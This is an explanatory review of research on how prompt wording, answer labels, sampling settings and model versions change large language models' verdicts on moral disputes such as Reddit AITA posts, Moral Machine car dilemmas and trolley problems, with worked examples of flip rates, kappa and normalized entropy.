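# How Prompt Wording and Model Version Change LLM Verdicts on Moral Disputes

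## How models are asked to judge moral disputes, and how instability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a large body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them for advice on quarrels with partners, relatives and colleagues, and researchers have tried to measure how the models judge these disputes. The usual method borrows from surveys and exams. The researcher gives the model a story about a dispute, lists the permitted answers, records the one the model picks (its *verdict*), and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of stories. Researchers then treat the resulting percentages as evidence of the model's moral outlook, or of how closely it matches human judgment.

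Those percentages are meaningful only if the verdicts stay the same when nothing morally important has changed. Verdicts often do change, and rewording the instructions, changing the answer format or using a different version of the model can turn "you were wrong" into "you were right".

### One test from start to finish

Much of this research takes its disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Someone (the "original poster", or OP) describes a quarrel and asks whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with one of five labels:

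- YTA ("You're the Asshole"): the narrator is at fault.
- NTA ("Not the Asshole"): the other party is at fault.
- ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"): both sides are at fault.
- NAH ("No Assholes Here"): nobody is at fault.
- INFO: the story leaves out something a judge would need.

Readers vote the replies up or down, and the label in the highest-scoring reply becomes the forum's official verdict. An invented post of the usual kind might run:

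> My flatmate borrows my bike at weekends, which is fine. Last Friday I told her I needed it the next morning for a job interview. She took it anyway because she was late for work, and I missed the interview. Now I keep it locked and won't give her a key. She says I'm punishing her for one mistake. AITA?

The model receives this story with a *classification prompt*, which specifies the verdicts it may give and how to give them. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used a prompt that introduces the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, asks whether the OP is the asshole, defines the five labels in the forum's own terms, and requests one label followed by a paragraph of explanation. A reply to the bicycle post (also invented) might give the verdict NTA and explain that the narrator gave fair warning and may lock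 up their own property. The researcher's script keeps only the label for scoring. This is a *forced choice* because the model must pick a label from the list, although it can withhold judgment by choosing INFO. Fewer than 0.1% of queries produced outright refusals, which the researchers either re-ran or recorded as INFO.

Researchers also choose where to put the instructions. A request to a commercial model usually has a *system message*, which holds standing instructions from the application's developer, and a *user message*, which holds what the person typed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen put the classification prompt in the system message and the post in the user message. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a later study of how retelling a Reddit dispute changes the verdict, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put both in the user message and also tested the effect of placement.

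The 2025 study ran 10,826 posts through seven models, and its simplest measure is the share of posts that get each label. Redditors had chosen NTA for 76.4% and YTA for 17%. GPT-4 came close, with 75% and 12.7%. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, blamed the narrator in 79% of posts and chose NTA in fewer than 1%. About three quarters of Mistral 7B's verdicts were NAH or ESH. The researchers read its explanations and found that it put a lot of weight on whether "asshole" was a fair word for anybody. Forum users treat the word as a marker of fault, so at least part of Mistral's apparent moral outlook came from how it interpreted that word in the prompt.

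### What the score stands for

Readers can take a table of verdicts as evidence of a model's agreement with human voters, its own stance, or its consistency, and they can easily confuse the three.

Agreement with voters can be misleading, though it seems the most solid measure because there is something to compare against. A program that labeled every post NTA would match the forum 76.4% of the time. GPT-4's label shares resembled the forum's, but its post-by-post agreement with Redditors was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

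Calling such agreement "accuracy" also assumes that the forum is right. Its official label comes from a single popular comment, however many people disagreed below it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, educated and liberal or libertarian. People who feel wronged are also more likely to post than people who have plainly done wrong, which helps explain why so many verdicts are NTA. In one of the real posts, the narrator's socially anxious sister asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception, and the narrator told her to do it herself. The forum's verdict was YTA. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave the same verdict, but Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 gave NTA, GPT-4 and Mistral gave NAH, and Gemma gave ESH. It is hard to say which of these is wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider "correctness" undefined in such cases, so nobody can dismiss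 a model's sensitivity to the prompt as random variation around a true value.

Treating the verdict as the model's own stance requires no answer key, but the stance has to be stable. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, argue that a single answer to a value question should not count as a stable belief unless it stays the same when the prompt changes. If the bicycle post gets NTA under one set of instructions and ESH under an equivalent set, a researcher who tried only the first would report a stance the model may not hold.

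Measuring consistency requires less than the other two readings, because it only involves comparing the model's verdicts with each other, without voters or a theory of right and wrong. Consistency alone doesn't make the verdicts good, since a program that always prints NTA is perfectly consistent. It is still worth measuring because the other two readings depend on it.

### Why the same prompt can get two answers

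A model may answer NTA on one run and YTA on the next, even when the prompt is identical. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called *sampling*. The *temperature* setting controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable option. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

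Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives the bicycle post a 70% chance of NTA and a 30% chance of YTA. Two runs would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At T = 0.4, the setting van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the odds of 7 to 3 become about 8.3 to 1, so NTA rises to 89% and two runs disagree about 19% of the time. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely word. If the model writes its explanation before the verdict, chance also affects the explanation, where one different word can change the text that follows, including the verdict.

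Setting the temperature to 0 reduces randomness, but according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a guide for programmers, Anthropic says this never guaranteed identical outputs. Researchers also increasingly cannot choose that setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, fail with an error. Users of OpenAI's developer forum reported the same obstacle in a thread on *GPT-5 models*, where, according to the error message, only the default temperature of 1 was allowed. However, a table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that GPT-5.2 accepts the setting when its reasoning is switched off. For many current models, researchers can still deal with randomness only by asking the same question repeatedly and counting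 how often each verdict appears.

### Counting the changes

A model's verdict totals are a poor measure of its stability, because thousands of individual verdicts can change between runs while the totals barely move. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran Gemma 7B three times over the full set of posts, and it chose NTA for 60.8%, 61.6% and 61.3% of them. But its post-by-post agreement with itself was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

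The most direct measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions. Imagine 200 posts judged twice, with only NTA and YTA in use:

| | Second run NTA | Second run YTA |
|---|---|---|
| First run NTA | 135 | 25 |
| First run YTA | 25 | 15 |

Each run answers NTA 80% of the time. The runs agree on 150 posts, or 75%, so the flip rate is 25%. Agreement is lower in the bottom row, where the second run blames only 15 of the 40 narrators blamed in the first.

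*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two lopsided judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent judges who each answer NTA 80% of the time would both answer NTA on 64% of posts (0.8 × 0.8) and both answer YTA on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%. With observed agreement of 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.34 and 0.41 quoted above are values of *Krippendorff's alpha*, a similar measure that can handle more than two runs at once.

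Kappa can also mislead, because it can be zero even when two raters almost always agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check whether the intended feature had changed in 100 of their rewritten stories. One reviewer answered yes every time and the other answered yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the stories. Kappa was still 0.00, because a reviewer who always answers yes would agree with the other 98% of the time whatever the stories contained. When one label is much more common than the others, as NTA is on this forum, a study should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

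Flip rate and kappa both compare whole sets of verdicts. To find out how unsettled a model is about one particular story, a researcher can put the question many times and compute the *normalized entropy* of the answers:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

K is the number of labels, p_k is the share of answers that got label k, and unused labels add nothing to the sum. Fifteen identical answers give 0, and three answers for each of the five labels give 1. Twelve NTA and three NAH answers give shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.50 in natural logarithms, and dividing by log 5, which is 1.61, gives about 0.31. The score depends only on the shares, so twelve NTA and three YTA answers would also score 0.31, even though the model would then have blamed the narrator three times instead of never.

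### The noise floor

Since a model can disagree with itself under an unchanged prompt, some flips will turn up in any experiment, including one where the new prompt does nothing. The flip rate between repeated runs of the same prompt is the *noise floor*, and it varies a good deal by model. van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated it by running each of 2,939 posts three times, and they took 15 samples each for a random 200 to compute the entropy:

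| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts | Mean normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 0.157 |

The middle column averages 8.3%. These percentages somewhat overstate the baseline disagreement between two single runs, because a post counts if even one of its three verdicts differs. When one verdict differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so DeepSeek's 13.4% corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 9%.

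Suppose a researcher rewords the instructions and 10% of verdicts change. With GPT-4.1, the rewording probably had an effect. With DeepSeek V3, asking the same question twice would change about as many verdicts, so the 10% alone would not show that the wording mattered. The direction of the flips can still help when the rate does not. Random flips between two runs go both ways about equally often. If there are ten flips and nine go from YTA to NTA, luck is a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would come up by chance about 2% of the time.

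This comparison is still needed at temperature 0. If a model assigns 51% probability to one verdict on a story and 49% to the other, it will return the first nearly every time, and a trivial edit may reverse it. The measured floor is then close to zero, so the flip looks like an effect of the edit, even though the two verdicts were almost equally likely before it.

### Where the concern came from

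Concern about prompts began with tasks that have right answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (October 2023) examined how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt formatting. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats that differed only in features such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Each prompt contained one or more solved examples. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the *spread*, the best accuracy minus the worst.

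The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one task, which asked what kind of stereotype a passage contained, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Using larger models, adding solved examples and training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the effect. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. It was hard to predict which format would do well, since one that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2024, recommended reporting a range of results over plausible formats instead of a single figure.

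Researchers disagree about how much of this instability comes from the models themselves. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to rigid scoring. One common scoring method ignores the model's written reply and compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. Sclar's team obtained most of their results this way. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Hua's team instead had a second LLM, called a *judge model*, compare each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

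That is a serious objection to the largest numbers, but it applies only partly to moral disputes, where the judge model has to classify the verdict in a reply without a correct answer to compare it with. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers, as it did with Gemma 7B on the Reddit posts. When human annotators checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions were either always right or always wrong across all 12 templates. Studies also continue to find large formatting effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between solved examples.

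Kamal and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt affects models' answers more on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. They gave three factual tests and three surveys of political and social values to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, at temperature 0, and varied the prompts in seven ways. For each question, they computed the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most frequent answer. This share averaged 0.849 for facts and 0.787 for values. The two averages were nearly equal when the researchers swapped words for near-synonyms (0.938 and 0.933). The gap was widest when they changed the order of the answer options, which lowered the averages to 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for values.

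## Renaming the options in self-driving-car dilemmas

Reddit posts contain so many details that it is hard to tell which ones made a model's verdict flip. Self-driving-car dilemmas have far fewer. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) presented this task to four models as text. Software can generate thousands of these dilemmas and change only the names of the two options, so they are a good way to test whether the names affect the verdict.

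In Case 1 of one scenario, the car drives straight on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The model must pick the case that is better for autonomous driving. An answer of "Case 1" spares the passengers.

### From paired choices to a preference

The groups in this scenario differ in age, in whether they are obeying the law and in whether they are inside the car, so a single answer doesn't show which difference decided it. The software therefore varies nine attributes at random over thousands of scenarios. Six describe who is at risk: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to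 swerve.

The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect*. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others stay constant. Suppose 2,000 scenarios set a younger group against an older one, and the model spares the young in 1,400 and the old in 600. The score for sparing the young is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means the model always spares the young, and −1 means it always spares the old.

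A preference for the young can be measured only if age isn't correlated with anything else in the scenarios. If the young were usually passengers, a preference for passengers would look like a preference for the young. A preference for whichever group appears first in the prompt could mislead in the same way. The human experiment randomized which outcome appeared on the left of the screen to prevent this, according to the notes in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023).

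### What Takemoto found in 2024

The four models were all current in 2023:

| Model | Scenarios | Usable answers | Three strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50,000 | 95% | larger group, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 95% | humans over pets, larger group, people obeying the law |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 50,000 | nearly 100% | pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
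| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 | 80% | larger group, high status, passengers over pedestrians |

Takemoto discarded replies without a clear choice of case. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 almost never gave one, so Takemoto excluded it from the study.

The 2024 paper concluded that most of the models broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and for saving more lives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern overall, and PaLM 2 was furthest from it, slightly favoring smaller groups and people of low status. Unlike humans, every model except Llama 2 mildly favored less fit people over athletes. Takemoto suggested that the models were more "uncompromising" than people, because many of their preferences were stronger.

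### The fault in the scenarios

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the Llama 2 experiment with the same settings and 50,000 scenarios, and got virtually identical results. Llama 2 favored larger groups, the old, people of high status, the fit, men, lawbreakers and passengers, and it favored swerving. When Oh and Demberg renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios, almost all of these preferences reversed.

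The renamed prompt made Llama 2 answer "(B)" nearly every time it gave a usable answer. A model that always picks the second option ignores who is in it, so it should show no moral preferences if the groups are balanced between the options. But Oh and Demberg checked the code that generated the scenarios and found that they were not. The code paired Case 1 with the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios about numbers, and with the old in 6,385 of 8,456 scenarios about age. It also paired Case 1 with high status, fitness, men and pets about three-quarters of the time. It never switched the positions of pedestrians and passengers, or of swerving and driving on.

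To see what such an imbalance does, imagine a model that picks the first-named case 90% of the time, whoever is in it. Give it 1,000 scenarios about age, in 750 of which choosing the first case spares the old:

- In those 750, it spares the old 675 times.
- In the other 250, it spares the old only when it picks the second case, which is 25 times.

The model's choices do not depend on age, but it appears to have a preference of 0.40 for the old because they survive in 700 scenarios and the young in 300.

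If the researcher balances the set, so that the first case spares the old in 500 scenarios and the young in the other 500, the old survive 450 + 50 = 500 times and the apparent preference correctly drops to zero. But most individual verdicts still depend on the order of the cases. If the researcher swaps the two groups and asks again, the model picks the same position both times in 82% of scenarios (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and so spares the other group.

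In general, if a group goes with the first case in a share *q* of scenarios, and the model picks the first case with probability *p* regardless of content, the false preference for that group is

(2q − 1) × (2p − 1)

With a three-to-one imbalance, this always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For Llama 2 under the "(A)/(B)" labels, *p* was close to zero, which gives about −0.5 on all six attributes that describe the victims and explains the wholesale reversal.

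It accounts for much less of Llama 2's original profile. Oh and Demberg describe the model as predominantly choosing Case 1, but the split in their replication was only 53% to 47%, which gives a false preference of 0.03 under the formula. Either the lean toward Case 1 was much stronger in some kinds of scenario than in others, or most of the original profile came from the content but did not persist when the labels changed.

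### Flip rates on balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg then rewrote the generator so that each group was equally likely to come first, and tested eight models: two versions of OLMo (an open model), Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran 50,000 scenarios on each model except GPT-4, where they ran 10,000 because of cost. The two OLMo versions chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and their preferences on many attributes were close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B and the two GPT models had more definite preferences, but on many attributes these differed from those in the 2024 study.

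For four of the open models they also measured how often the verdict on a scenario changed when the prompt did. They used 16 prompts, eight with each pair of labels. These are some of the flip rates, measured against the original "Case 1/Case 2" prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1/Case 2" becomes "(A)/(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
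| Labels swapped, scenarios stay in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels stay in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars around the scenarios | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

Some of these flips are ordinary randomness. The temperature was 0.6, and Oh and Demberg don't report how often verdicts flip when the unchanged prompt is run twice. If we assume that rewording only adds flips, each model's smallest flip rate suggests a rough upper limit on its random flips. For Llama 3.1 70B that limit is about 11%, so the double bars may have had no effect, but the 20% from relabeling and the 37% from swapped labels are too large to be randomness alone.

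The figures in Mistral's column fit a preference for a position in the prompt better than a preference for a particular label, which is how Oh and Demberg interpret them. A model that preferred the label "Case 1" would flip whether the researcher moved the labels or the scenarios, but Mistral flipped in only 10% of scenarios when the labels moved and in 78% when the scenarios did. Llama 2, by contrast, strongly preferred "Case 1" in the first experiment with the labels swapped, even though that case now came second. A researcher who randomized the labels but always printed the same group first would detect Llama 2's preference and miss Mistral's.

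The largest flip rate came from an instruction meant to prevent refusals. Llama 2 often replied that it could not choose, so one prompt told it never to start a response with "I". Combined with the "(A)/(B)" labels, this instruction changed 97% of Llama 2's verdicts, whereas guessing would change only half. The model had gone from mostly choosing Case 1 to always choosing "(B)", which is nearly a perfect reversal. Oh and Demberg found that the most disruptive prompt differed by model. Llama 3 8B's preferences moved most when the prompt used the "(A)/(B)" labels and swapped the scenarios, and Mistral's when it swapped the scenarios but kept the original labels.

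Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict across all 16 prompts in 12.6% of scenarios, Llama 3 8B in 1.3%, Mistral in five scenarios out of 50,000 and Llama 2 in none. These figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because one differing verdict in 16 is enough to exclude a scenario. If each of the 15 alternative prompts independently flipped 10% of verdicts, only 21% of scenarios would keep the same verdict across all 16.

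### Some attributes are steadier than others

Oh and Demberg next picked out about 1,000 scenarios for each of the six attributes that describe the victims, choosing ones in which the groups differed in that respect alone. Here they counted a flip if any of three verdicts differed: the one under the original prompt, the one under a variant with "Case" labels, and the one under the same variant with "(A)/(B)". The averages over seven variants were:

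| Attribute | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 73% | 30% | 45% | 22% |
| Humans or pets | 88% | 36% | 56% | 16% |
| Age | 90% | 56% | 54% | 59% |
| Social status | 51% | 47% | 59% | 45% |
| Fitness | 82% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| Gender | 80% | 66% | 67% | 70% |

Llama 3 8B did somewhat better than guessing, particularly on numbers. Three random verdicts on a two-way choice disagree 75% of the time, and Oh and Demberg describe the model's rates as close to 50%. They conclude that it cannot reliably distinguish any of the attributes, but 50% is the guessing rate for two verdicts, not three.

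Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts were far more stable on pets and numbers than on gender, fitness or age. Its preference was firmest in dilemmas between humans and pets, where five of the seven variants produced flip rates between 4% and 7%. But swapping the labels raised the rate to 54%, and asking what was better "for you" raised it to 31%.

### The same prompts with an easy answer

To check whether the models were simply unable to follow the instructions, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios without a dilemma, in which one case kills a group and the other spares the same group without harming anyone. They balanced the position of the right answer and reused all 16 prompts.

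| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, "Case" labels | 90% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Average accuracy, "(A)/(B)" labels | 51% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Right under all 16 prompts | 4% | 27% | 23% | 65% |

Llama 2's accuracy on the control is no better than chance with "(A)/(B)", so its trouble with those labels has little to do with morality. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, could read the scenarios and name the right case under nearly every control prompt, though printing "(B)" before "(A)" cut its accuracy to 79%. Most of its instability must therefore come from having to choose between two bad outcomes.

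Oh and Demberg infer that the large models fail at moral reasoning. The control doesn't establish that. It is an easy test, since the wrong case mentions death and the right one mentions sparing people, and a model could pass by matching words. More importantly, trivial edits easily reverse near-even verdicts, so high flip rates on gender are what we should expect from a judge who sees nothing to choose between a man and a woman. They would count as a failure of reasoning only if the model had a settled view and the labels overrode it. (Separating a model's habits about position and wording from its judgment takes a more elaborate design, which researchers have developed for yes-or-no questions.)

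### Which of the 2024 conclusions survive

Oh and Demberg say that earlier conclusions about LLMs' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", which is right about several of Takemoto's findings but too strong about others.

Llama 2's reported preferences should be discarded because changing the option labels reversed nearly all of them. The models' reported preference for the less fit should be discarded too. On balanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 64% of its usable answers. If it favored Case 2 as much in 2024, the imbalance in the earlier scenarios would have produced a false preference of about 0.14 for the less fit, which is larger than the reported preference of about 0.1. Oh and Demberg found no clear preference on fitness after balancing the groups.

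The preference for pedestrians is in doubt for a similar reason. Choosing Case 2 always spared the pedestrians in the 2024 scenarios, so nobody can use those data to separate a preference for pedestrians from a preference for Case 2. A habit of choosing Case 2 might also explain PaLM 2's unusual profile, because it would push the model toward everything it favored: pedestrians, humans, women, smaller groups, people of low status and the less fit. This is a guess, since nobody has retested PaLM 2 on balanced scenarios. All of these problems also affect the ranking of models by closeness to humans, which combines all nine preferences.

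I would still keep two findings about GPT-4, its preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), a follow-up covering 52 models, reports scores above 0.9 for both, compared with about 0.6 for people. The imbalance cannot create a preference above 0.5, and a lean towards Case 2 would have worked against larger groups. A score of 0.9 means that GPT-4 spared the humans in 95% of scenarios, so it must have spared them in at least 80% of the scenarios where they were in the less common position. My reservation is that Oh and Demberg never tried the "(A)/(B)" labels on either GPT model.

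Takemoto's suggestion that models are more uncompromising than people does not follow even from the reliable numbers. The human score of 0.6 is an average over millions of people who disagree with one another. GPT-4's score comes from one model's repeated answers, and a model with only a slight preference would still score close to 1 if it acted on it every time.

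## Rewording the trolley problem

Takemoto discarded replies in which a model did not choose a case. Two later studies gave OpenAI's models the trolley problem and got far more of these non-answers, up to 89% in one condition. How researchers handle these replies partly determines whether the models look utilitarian.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Should they pull the lever? In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and save the five. Should anyone push him?

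Utilitarians judge acts by the total good and harm they produce, so they will normally approve of both pulling the lever and pushing the man, because one death is better than five. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. Many philosophers who accept such a theory would pull the lever but not push the man.

### The claim that reasoning makes models utilitarian

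In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per dilemma at the default settings. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by instructions to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die, as a check that the model had understood the case. The footbridge prompt had the same form and asked "Should I push the person off the bridge?"

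Many replies were neither yes nor no. The researchers separated evasions, which discussed the difficulty of the dilemma without committing to an answer, from flat refusals to help:

| | Yes | No | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

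Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew. They asked whether smarter models might be more open to "the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism" because rights are harder to put into operation. Similarly, Joshua Greene has argued that in humans, utilitarian judgments come from slow deliberation and deontological ones from emotion. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to see whether the answers were consistent.

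### Four versions of the question

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, did vary them. In March 2026 he tested the same dated release of GPT-4o, along with the non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, and o3-mini was its closest successor.

He first repeated the original experiment, with 1,000 requests for each model and dilemma. The broad pattern held on the trolley problem, where GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time and o3-mini 100%. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes 99% of the time, which is hard to explain if reasoning is what produces the utilitarian answer.

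Himmelreich then sent 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, using four main prompts:

- **Original:** the wording from the first study.
- **Reversed order:** "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".
- **Described:** an account of the people at risk and the consequences of acting or doing nothing, in place of the dilemma's name. It still asks "Should I pull the lever?"
- **Neutral:** "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Himmelreich calls this neutral because it does not depend on who is acting.

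These are the percentages of yes answers:

| | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
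| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

With 100 requests, sampling error is at most about 10 points in either direction, so chance does not explain the large differences. GPT-4o's 14% on the original prompt is also well below its 30% nine days earlier. On the trolley problem, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears under the described and neutral prompts. On the footbridge problem, none of GPT-4o's replies recommend the push, while the share of o3-mini's replies that do rises from almost none to 71%.

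### Were refusals hiding a yes?

Himmelreich argues that "Should I pull the lever?" sounds like a request for advice about killing someone, so GPT-4o's safety training leads it to refuse or evade. On this account, those responses lowered the share of yes answers, and the first study was wrong to interpret the low share as a moral reluctance to sacrifice one person for five.

Under the original trolley prompt, o3 answered yes 86 times, gave 14 non-answers and never answered no. Its yes rate rose to 97% under the neutral prompt, which is about what we would expect if it had given the non-answers in place of yes answers.

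GPT-4o's results are harder to explain. Its 100 replies to the original prompt consisted of 14 yes answers, 17 no answers, 48 evasions and 21 refusals. If the refusals had only masked a consistent yes, nearly all the clear answers should have been yes, but slightly more than half were no. When Himmelreich also asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered no 59 times and yes 38 times, with three evasions and no refusals. Non-answers also don't fully explain the original gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini. Dropping evasions and refusals from the first study's trolley data raises GPT-4o's share of yes answers to 57%, still about 43 points below o1-mini's.

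The described prompt also counts against the explanation. It keeps the words "Should I", yet GPT-4o answered it every time, so asking for advice is not enough to produce a refusal. Some of the evasions may have occurred simply because the original prompt never says what the scenario is. In the larger replication, about 50 of GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies mainly asked for more details.

Himmelreich's explanation leaves out another difference between the trolley prompts. The original and reversed prompts ask how many people will die, but the described and neutral versions do not. GPT-4o flatly refused to answer the trolley problem only under the original and reversed prompts, so the request for a death toll could have triggered the refusals as easily as the request for advice. Testing this would require replacing "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to" and changing nothing else.

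So Himmelreich is right that a refusal is poor evidence of a moral stance, but his experiment does not isolate what caused the refusals.

### How to score a refusal

The choice matters most on the footbridge, where the reasoning models refused most often. These figures come from Himmelreich's 1,000 requests per model with the original prompt:

| Model | No clear answer | Yes, as a share of all replies | Yes, as a share of clear answers |
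|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 3.4% | 30% |
| o3 | 52.7% | 10.2% | 22% |

If every reply counts, o3 is the most utilitarian model and o3-mini ranks third, behind a model without reasoning. Counting only clear answers moves o3-mini to first, though its 34 "yes" and 81 "no" answers are the same in both calculations.

Pfeffer and colleagues excluded refusals but kept evasions in their main figure. This raised o1-mini's share of yes answers in the footbridge case from 40% to 60% and gave a difference of nearly 60 points between the models.

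Dropping refusals is safe only if the model would have answered the refused requests the same way as the others. Himmelreich's variants suggest that it wouldn't. When he reversed "Yes or No" on the footbridge, o3-mini's refusals fell from 86 to 52 and its no answers rose from 12 to 46, while its yes answers stayed at 2. When he described the scenario instead, o3-mini refused none of the 100 requests and answered yes to 71. No one could have predicted these results from the 14 clear answers to the original prompt.

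Another approach is to treat a refusal as a choice. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, scores any refusal or unreadable reply as the outcome that follows if nobody acts, on the grounds that inaction also has foreseeable consequences. By that rule, o3-mini would have declined to push the man in 96.6% of Himmelreich's requests, making it look more opposed to pushing than GPT-4o-mini, at 92.3%. The rule makes sense for a model that controls the trolley, because a refusal leaves the trolley running, but less sense for a model giving advice, since the person who asked can still act.

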